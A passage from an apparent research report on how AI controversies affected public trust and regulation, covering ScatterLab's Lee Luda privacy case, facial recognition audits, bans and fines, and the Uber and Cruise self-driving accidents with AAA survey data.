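South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation the day after the suspension. On 28 April 2021 it found eight violations of the country's data protection law and ordered ScatterLab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. The total consisted of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The commission had not previously punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

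In its defence, ScatterLab cited its terms of service. People who logged in to its apps accepted a clause letting the company use their data for "New Service Development". The commission decided that this was not explicit consent, because someone who wanted dating advice could not have guessed from those words that the company would use their messages to build a chatbot. ScatterLab had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it was collected.

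The company had also posted AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, from October 2019. The files included 1,431 KakaoTalk messages containing 22 first names, 34 locations and the nature of some relationships. The law forbids companies to include identifying information in pseudonymised data they give to others. The company also faced accusations of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, since none of its services checked users' ages.

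The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, admitted that even the experts it consulted had disagreed. Their disagreement, and the fact that clauses like "New Service Development" are common, suggest that ScatterLab may have believed this one was enough. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have thought the clause covered the other person in the chat.

About 400 people had sued ScatterLab, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found no clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which is exempt from the consent rules. Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the damages were 100,000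 to 400,000 won each and that the company appealed.

These plaintiffs had more success in court than Andrew Prismall did in London, but the sums are small. If all 400 original claimants received the maximum, ScatterLab would owe them 160 million won. The judgment awards nothing to the rest of the 600,000 users whose chats the company took.

### ScatterLab's return

ScatterLab relaunched Luda on 27 October 2022, on its own app. The most important change was that the new version generated its sentences instead of retrieving them, so it no longer sent out messages that people had written to each other. The company had also pseudonymised the personal information in its training data, and it added software to detect abusive users and introduced penalties for them. Lee reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of replies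 in a random sample were safe. That is a good score, but the first Luda had 80 million conversations within days. Even with only one reply in each, a 0.44% failure rate would have meant about 350,000 unsafe replies.

ScatterLab's real recovery came from another product, Zeta, which launched in April 2024 and lets users invent characters and play out stories with them. The company turned a profit seven months later. By mid-2025 its quarterly sales were about 5.2 billion won, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). The 2021 fine was roughly 2% of that amount. In the first quarter of 2026, Zeta ranked third in the world among AI companion apps by revenue, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported by DigitalToday (2026).

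User counts vary a good deal depending on who counted. The figures below come from Financial News, Moon's *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (2025), and 이's *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'* (2026), published by ZDNet Korea.

| Period | Zeta's users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1.1 million a month; 3 million in total | ScatterLab |
| June 2025 | 3.04 million, South Korea, mobile only | WiseApp |
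| August 2025 | About 900,000 a month | ScatterLab |
| First half of 2026 | 1.29 million a month on average | Mobile Index |

According to WiseApp, South Koreans spent 52.5 million hours on Zeta's mobile app in June 2025 and 42.5 million on ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT had six times as many users.

ScatterLab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon that "we could not afford another mistake" when describing the company's new anonymisation procedures and its use of outside experts. The company seems to have worked on the problem the commission punished it for, but its next controversy was about a different one, minors' exposure to sexual and violent role-play. Parliament called ScatterLab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, as a witness in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 session broke down before anyone could question Kim, who then missed two hearings in October 2026, citing trips abroad.

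On the day of the first missed hearing, ScatterLab announced that it would limit minors to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won of spending a month. A competitor had announced the same limits a month earlier, as 이 (2026) reported in *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*. In November, Zeta disappeared from Apple's App Store for new users, shortly after Apple tightened its rules on AI-generated content. Neither company has confirmed the reason.

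### What Luda changed in Korean rules

The 2021 ruling established that South Korea's ordinary privacy law applied to AI training, and that a vague clause about new services did not give a company permission to reuse private messages. The commission then offered AI developers a self-checklist on personal information and on-site advice. In August 2022, ScatterLab published its own ethics checklist for chatbots, which it had written with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. The disgraced company had more relevant experience than most, but also an obvious interest in what the checklist said.

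Other changes are harder to trace to Luda. In March 2021, two months after the suspension, the commission was already proposing higher maximum fines for privacy violations. Yoon said these were meant to reflect practice overseas, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair*. Luda may have made the proposal easier to defend, but as Birkland warned about focusing events, people can credit a scandal with reforms that were already under way.

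On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that loosens the law, letting developers use lawfully collected personal information for AI beyond its original purpose. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) lists the conditions. The developer must show either that pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be good enough or that the public interest requires the personal data. It must also disclose the practice in its privacy policy, and the commission reviews the use.

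Once the amendment is in force, a company will be able to ask permission to reuse data in a way that the commission punished in 2021. ScatterLab might not have received permission, since it is doubtful that a virtual friend serves the public interest. But five years after the scandal, legislators were more worried about a shortage of training data than about a repeat of the Luda case.

### Trust in the two companies

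Tay was mainly a competence failure, since Microsoft did not intend to offend anyone and took the chatbot down quickly. Luda's hateful replies were also a competence failure, but ScatterLab's use of private messages looked to many people like disregard for others. Research on the trust asymmetry would therefore predict more lasting damage to ScatterLab than to Microsoft. ScatterLab was also a start-up known for one chatbot, so it could not rely on goodwill from other products as Microsoft could.

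Testing that prediction would require surveys of trust in each company from before and after its chatbot controversy. Oh's study and the Korean press reports describe public outrage and count users, but do not measure this change. Measuring it would also have been difficult. Most South Koreans probably had no opinion of ScatterLab before December 2020, so a poll would have recorded first impressions rather than lost trust. People's views of Microsoft drew on decades of using Windows and Office, and Tay's one day on Twitter could easily have changed them by less than an ordinary survey can detect.

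Zeta's popularity shows that ScatterLab's reputation did not stop it from building a large business, but it does not show whether the Luda scandal did lasting damage to public trust in the company. ScatterLab estimated in 2025 that most of Zeta's users were under 20, so they were about 15 or younger when Luda was suspended. Many may never have heard of the scandal, or may not know that the same company made both products. South Koreans' high trust in ChatGPT suggests that Luda did not put them off chatbots, but it is not evidence that the people whose messages ScatterLab used have forgiven the company.

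## Facial recognition: bans, company withdrawals and returns, 2018 onwards

Facial recognition, software that analyses or matches images of faces, left better evidence of the effects of public controversy than the chatbots Tay and Lee Luda did. Researchers tested the same companies' products on the same photographs before and after a controversy. Nobody ran a comparable test to show how much public criticism of Tay or Lee Luda changed later chatbots. Pollsters also asked how much people trusted both the police and technology companies with facial recognition, and enough time has passed to check which of the companies' promises lasted.

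### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold them to software developers, Megvii under the name Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other), so a program could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned people.

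Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped the first three as lighter and the last three as darker.

The programs misclassified between 6.3% and 12.1% of all faces. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the collection but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors.

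One possible explanation was that the European parliaments had published better photographs. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Photo quality therefore could not fully explain the gap. The cause might still have been facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the companies' training data, rather than skin colour itself.

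Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, though people often confused the two when they later argued about policing. But the concern also applied to identification. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms. When they checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

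### What changed after the companies were named

The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small American company.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
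|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

This is unusually direct evidence that public criticism changed products. After most controversies, outsiders have only a company's word that its product has improved. Here, independent testers used the same photographs in both audits, and the companies left out of the first one provided a rough comparison. Amazon had at least as much money and talent as IBM, yet its program did about as badly on darker-skinned women in 2018 as IBM's had in 2017. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies in the first audit took about six months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates.

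However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse starting point. Darker-skinned women saw the largest gains partly because the programs had almost no errors left to correct on lighter-skinned men. The companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait. Even so, it is unlikely that three competitors all happened to plan a fix for the same fault in the same half-year.

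IBM's response also caused a new problem. To make its training data more diverse, it collected photos of faces from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without its users' consent. A company can become more competent in response to one controversy and give people a reason to doubt its integrity in the process.

### Amazon and the members of Congress

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Amazon's Rekognition on a task closer to police work. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the group loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone who had been arrested.

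Each member's face was compared with 25,000 others, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the error rate was about one in 480,000. Even at that rate, one member in 19 was falsely matched, and a police force with a larger database would get more false matches. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 white members.

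Amazon objected that the ACLU had run its test at Rekognition's default threshold of 80%. Rekognition scores each pair of faces, and the customer sets the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising this threshold removes false matches but also loses some true ones. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports that an Amazon spokesperson said 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. In a blog post quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the company recommended 99%. It also reran the test on a larger set of faces and reported no false matches.

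Amazon was right that the threshold matters, but its own advice had been inconsistent. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites a 2017 tutorial that Amazon wrote with a sheriff's office in Oregon. The tutorial explained how to search arrest photographs and set the threshold at 85%, which was much closer to the ACLU's setting than to the one Amazon defended a year later.

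Two of the falsely matched members, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, wrote to Amazon's chief executive on the day of the results to demand a meeting, according to the ACLU. When Raji and Buolamwini published their audit the following January, Amazon called it "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. IBM and Microsoft, by contrast, had presented their updates as a response to the first audit.

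### The bans of 2019 and the withdrawals of 2020

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within months, and Boston and Portland did so in 2020. Before the audits, the ACLU was already pressing cities to take control of police surveillance in general, and facial recognition was a good example of why they should. The audits gave campaigners a simple argument for the bans.

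The companies pulled back in June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face matching for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it.

No new findings about the products had come out that month. Gender Shades was more than two years old, and Amazon had spent most of that time defending Rekognition. The killing had nothing to do with facial recognition, but it made selling surveillance tools to the police look very bad, and the audits already provided a reason to stop. This fits Birkland's account of focusing events, in which a shock creates an opportunity to adopt an existing proposal.

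### American cities and states change their minds

Some of the bans were short-lived. Virginia's took effect in 2021 and ended in July 2022. According to Carrier Management (2022), a surge in crime and more lobbying from developers threatened this and other bans. New Orleans had banned the technology at the end of 2020. Homicide reports there had risen by 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police chief asked for the ban to be lifted. The council voted to lift it on 21 July 2022. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) reported that police could again use facial recognition to investigate crimes, subject to new "guardrails". The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it had an interest in presenting the bans as losing support.

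California also let a temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapse. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports that an attempt in the state senate to make the ban permanent failed.

The reversals do not show that Americans had regained trust in the developers. The politicians who argued for them talked about murder rates, and a voter can want the police to have a tool without thinking any better of the company that makes it. The critics also got some of what they wanted. Virginia's new law required the software to reach a set level of accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups, which is close to what Gender Shades had recommended to the industry.

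New Orleans then went further than its new rules seemed to allow. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs a network of cameras around the city. From 2022 it used live facial recognition to scan everyone who passed and alert officers on their phones when a face matched a watchlist. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 after a *Washington Post* story raised questions about their legality, and then asked the council to loosen the rules. In September, Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council had put off its decision.

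By then, accuracy was no longer the main issue. French (2025) reported in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that critics feared live tracking would help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The city said it would not lend the tool to ICE for surveillance, but Louisiana law requires local officials to assist the agency. Elsewhere, live scanning remained much less acceptable than searching for a suspect after a crime. *Project Dystopia*, by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the New Orleans plan, lists Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Utah, Maine and Vermont as states that do not allow indiscriminate live use. Virginia is on that list even though it dropped its broader ban, which suggests that many legislators have settled on regulating searches after a crime and forbidding live scanning.

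### Britain expands first and legislates later

Britain never had a comparable ban. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's use of the technology had therefore breached Bridges' right to privacy. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) summarises the ruling generously. It says that the courts did not find the practice unlawful and that a legal framework existed, but that the force had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots.

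The police tightened their rules and kept using facial recognition. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, at least 13 forces have used live facial recognition. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that no Act of Parliament deals specifically with the technology or its use by police. The campaign group Big Brother Watch made this its main complaint in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), and said that facial recognition had spread among police forces and private companies despite this.

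The government opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025. Researchers at the University of Reading pointed out that, before it closed, ministers announced an increase in the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. The government had apparently already decided to have more cameras and was consulting only on how to regulate them.

The Home Office responded on 4 November 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a law that would let police use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Forces would need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the rules will also apply to other public bodies,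 and a separate code will cover shops and other businesses.

Eight years after Gender Shades, officials treat bias testing as a condition for using facial recognition, although many campaigners had hoped that concerns about bias would stop its use. Civil liberties groups still called live use intrusive and indiscriminate, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, and bias testing would not resolve that objection.

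The government's evidence of success is also weaker than it sounds. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. But the announcement gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

None of this was law by late November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but listed questions it left open, including what would count as necessary and proportionate use, how the rules for businesses would be enforced, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is supposed to settle these questions, had not yet reached Parliament.

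### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had never promised restraint, gained the most from the larger firms' retreat. It became widely known in January 2020, when the *New York Times* reported that it had copied about three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of a stranger, the software finds the photographs with the most similar numbers and shows where on the internet they came from. The people in those photographs had not agreed to have them copied or searched.

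Amazon's critics had complained largely about a failure of competence, which a better product might have fixed. Clearview had deliberately taken people's photographs to build its database, which its critics saw as a failure of integrity, and better accuracy would only strengthen their objection.

European regulators responded with some of the largest fines in this field. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had ignored its order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union and says EU data protection law does not apply to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb said regulators had found no way to enforce the fines when it filed a criminal complaint against the company in October 2025. The fines total more than €95 million, but they seem to have done Clearview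 little harm beyond ending its chances of doing business in Europe.

In Britain, the ICO, which had declined to fine anyone over the Royal Free's records, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back.

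American courts had more power over the company, and the results were more concrete. In May 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the ACLU in Illinois. It agreed never to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, and not to sell to the Illinois police for five years. In a separate class action, Clearview could not afford to pay the people whose photos it had collected. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, so their compensation depends on how well the company does.

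Clearview could still sell to police outside Illinois and to the federal government. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches and that the database had grown to 30 billion images. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract worth several million dollars with the company. The scandal closed the private market to Clearview, but the publicity may have helped it sell to police, for whom the huge collection of faces was the main attraction.

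The EU's AI Act, which also regulates general-purpose models, has since banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban took effect in February 2025. It gives regulators a clearer rule than data protection law did, but they would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

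### Facebook's face tagging

Facebook had an even larger collection of labelled faces, supplied by its users. From 2010, when someone uploaded a photograph, the site compared the faces in it with stored templates of their friends' faces and suggested names. The feature was on by default for most users for years.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. Individuals can sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook users sued under the act in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people claimed shares of several hundred dollars each.

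Andrew Prismall's case for the Royal Free patients failed because English judges assessed it using a hypothetical patient who had suffered no serious intrusion. Illinois residents, by contrast, did not have to prove distress or any other harm beyond the violation itself, so a judge could treat more than a million people alike. Whether a developer pays for a controversy can depend less on public anger than on whether the law sets damages for each violation.

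In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the templates of more than a billion people. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) describes this as a reaction to public backlash and quotes the company's reference to "growing concerns". The backlash was real, but the company had also had to pay to settle a case in Illinois, and it later paid another $1.4 billion to settle a similar one in Texas. Meta kept the underlying software and said it still saw uses for the technology.

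Meta returned to facial recognition in October 2024 with two narrower products. One compares faces in suspicious advertisements with celebrities' profile pictures to catch scams that use their images. The other lets people locked out of their accounts prove who they are with a video of their face. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. These uses are much easier to defend than the old system because they do not need a permanent template of everyone in a photograph.

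The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to its smart glasses so that wearers could identify strangers. According to the newspaper, an internal document suggested releasing the product when campaign groups would be busy with other issues. If so, Meta had learned from the first controversy that public opposition matters, but had not learned to consult the public before a release.

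An experiment by Prissé and colleagues suggests why that approach is risky. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary AI companies and said how much they trusted each one. Clear explanations of the technology and attention to public feedback raised trust the most, while technical performance and data quality mattered less. Reactions to imaginary companies may not carry over to one that people have used for 15 years. But the result implies that lowering an error rate, as Microsoft did, may do little for a company's reputation if the public mainly wants to know what the company is doing and have a say in it.

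### Which promises lasted

Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely in May 2021, and Microsoft kept its restriction on sales to American police. Both promises lasted for years after the protests ended, but they were narrow. Amazon's covered only police use of face matching in criminal investigations, so it did not prevent the company from adding facial recognition to its Ring doorbells in December 2025. That feature identifies familiar people who come to the owner's door, and it also scans other visitors' faces without their consent.

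IBM's promise had sounded the broadest, but its record is the most doubtful. In 2023 *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates reported that the company had signed a contract of about £54.7 million for a British government biometrics platform, which was to include facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that it had given up only "general-purpose" facial recognition and that this system had a specific purpose. Its 2020 letter did use the term "general-purpose", so the defence is technically sound, but few people who read the headlines that June would have expected such a contract.

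The companies also lost little business by making these promises. Specialist suppliers such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France already served much of the police market, and Clearview was growing quickly. A police department that lost access to Rekognition could buy another system. A court settlement binds Clearview to its restrictions in the United States, so they do not depend on its goodwill. Voluntary promises seem to last when companies lose little by keeping them and the wording is loose enough to allow new products.

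### Trust in the police and in companies with the same tool

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed US adults in June 2019, a month after San Francisco's ban, and found that 56% trusted law enforcement agencies to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. The technology was the same, so the 20-point gap between police and technology companies must come from what people thought of each user or how they expected it to use the tool.

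British opinion was similar. In *Beyond face value* (2019), a survey of 4,109 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, 70% would let the police use facial recognition in criminal investigations, but only 7% would let supermarkets use it to track shoppers. When the survey described a case of police use, 29% were uncomfortable, and 60% of that group said they did not trust the police to use it ethically. Shops tracking customers made 77% uncomfortable, and 70% of that group gave distrust of companies as a reason. About 17% of all respondents were therefore uncomfortable with police use and cited distrust, compared with about 54% for shops.

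This comparison exaggerates the difference between the police and shops, because catching criminals is a more popular aim than selling groceries. In a fair test, respondents would judge a shop and a police force using facial recognition to look for the same thief. Pew's wording only partly avoids this problem, since respondents probably imagined a different use for each institution.

Support for police use was also conditional. In the British survey, 55% wanted the government to limit it to specific circumstances. People from ethnic minorities were more likely than the public as a whole to want a chance to consent or opt out (56% against 46%), which may be because the software misidentified them most often.

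Later surveys still found more support than opposition to police use. In a November 2021 Pew survey, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. In England and Wales, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a January 2025 Home Office survey of 3,920 people, in which 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* again found support in February 2026, along with clear discomfort with AI chatbots.

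These figures cannot be read as a trend because the questions differed. The 70% figure from 2019 comes from respondents choosing acceptable purposes from a list, on the assumption that safeguards were in place, while the 64% figure from 2025 comes from a question about overall support for police use. Pew also changed its question, from trust in 2019 to benefits to society in 2021. The surveys do rule out a collapse in support for police use, but the changes in wording could easily hide a fall of a few points after the Clearview revelations or the 2020 protests.

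The surveys also covered opinions of the police, or of technology companies in general, but not of the firms that make the software in police vans. Few people could name those firms, and only a quarter of the 2025 respondents had heard at least a fair amount about police use of facial recognition. A developer that sells to the police can therefore benefit somewhat from the public's trust in the police, as long as it stays out of the news.

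Facial recognition benefits less from the police's standing among people who distrust them. In the 2025 survey, support for police use was 81% among people who trusted the police completely, 46% among those who did not trust them very much and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Even in this last group, only 39% were opposed.

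## Self-driving cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents, 2018 onwards

Self-driving cars allow a better test of how far a scandal moves opinion than facial recognition does, because pollsters changed their questions about facial recognition too often to measure the shift. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed drivers since 2016 about whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. It ran one survey about three months before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and another about a month afterwards.

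### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it registered that a collision was imminent, normal braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation and to leave the emergency to the driver. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic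 braking. The driver was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The board voted 3–0 that the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). But it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, both of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Most of these findings point to a lack of competence, but when a company disables a working safety system without fully replacing it, people can easily suspect it of disregard for others.

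Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. Among other changes, it kept Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. The accident had set the programme back, but Uber was also losing a lot of money that year and getting rid of other expensive projects, so the sale can't be attributed to the crash alone.

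### AAA's readings before and after the crash

Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that the share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

The table also includes AAA's other readings. The early ones come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Gajanan's *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017), and the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019). Those from 2022 onwards come from AAA Oregon (2023), The Autopian, Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, and InsideEVs.

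| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 (after the Uber crash) | 73% | – | – |
| Early 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| January 2024 (after the Cruise accident) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The 2019 survey had 1,008 respondents (Insurance Journal, 2019). If the surveys just before and after the crash were about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so the ten-point rise was probably real. By early 2019 the figure had fallen by only two points, too little to distinguish from no change.

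The cause of the rise is harder to identify. A Tesla driver died in a crash in California in the same month as Herzberg (Insurance Journal, 2018), and General Motors (GM) had reported six crashes involving its self-driving cars the previous autumn. The December 2017 reading may also have been a poor baseline, because it followed a 15-point fall in less than a year. The three readings before Herzberg's death average 72%, one point below the reading after it, and measured fear was lower in April 2018 than in early 2017.

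The later figures are also hard to interpret, because AAA changed its method in 2021, according to CarPro. The 2019 survey was by telephone, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* notes, while most people answered the 2025 one online. In the reported figures, the whole rise had disappeared by 2022, and the January 2025 reading was two points below the one from just before the crash. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives the 2025 sample as 888 drivers out of 1,095 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. People who see "unsure" on a screen may choose it more readily than people talking to an interviewer, and 30% were unsure in 2022. Some of the apparent recovery between 2019 and 2022 could therefore come from the new method.

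The table does not include AAA's 2020 and 2021 surveys. The headline of AAA's 2020 release, "Self-Driving Cars Stuck in Neutral on the Road to Acceptance", suggests that trust had not recovered. In a separate yearly survey by AAA's research charity, attitudes also changed only marginally from 2018 to 2020 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020*, 2022).

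The largest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, came nearly five years after the Uber crash and before Cruise's serious accident. Since fear can rise that much without either event, Herzberg's death may not explain all of the 2018 rise.

### What Cruise did not show the regulator

Cruise, a subsidiary of GM, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market streets and fled. A Cruise car then struck the woman and stopped. It tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

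The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise had shown it footage of the accident but had neither shown nor mentioned the car's second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another government agency, according to its statement quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*.

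On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) cites findings that the cars were not safe for the public and that testing them posed an unreasonable risk to the public, along with a rule against misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but within days it grounded its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*).

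A human driver had caused the first collision, so Cruise might have survived the accident if people had seen it only as a failure of competence. The missing footage also gave them a reason to doubt the company's honesty. Cover-ups were among the events most damaging to trust in Slovic's questionnaire, and California's regulator had accused Cruise of something close to one.

Cruise announced in April 2024 that it planned to return to the road. In December 2024, GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) attributes Cruise's collapse to high costs and to poor crisis management after the accident. GM might have given up on Cruise anyway, but a year without a driverless service made it much harder for Cruise to catch up with Waymo.

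### Whether the damage spread to Waymo

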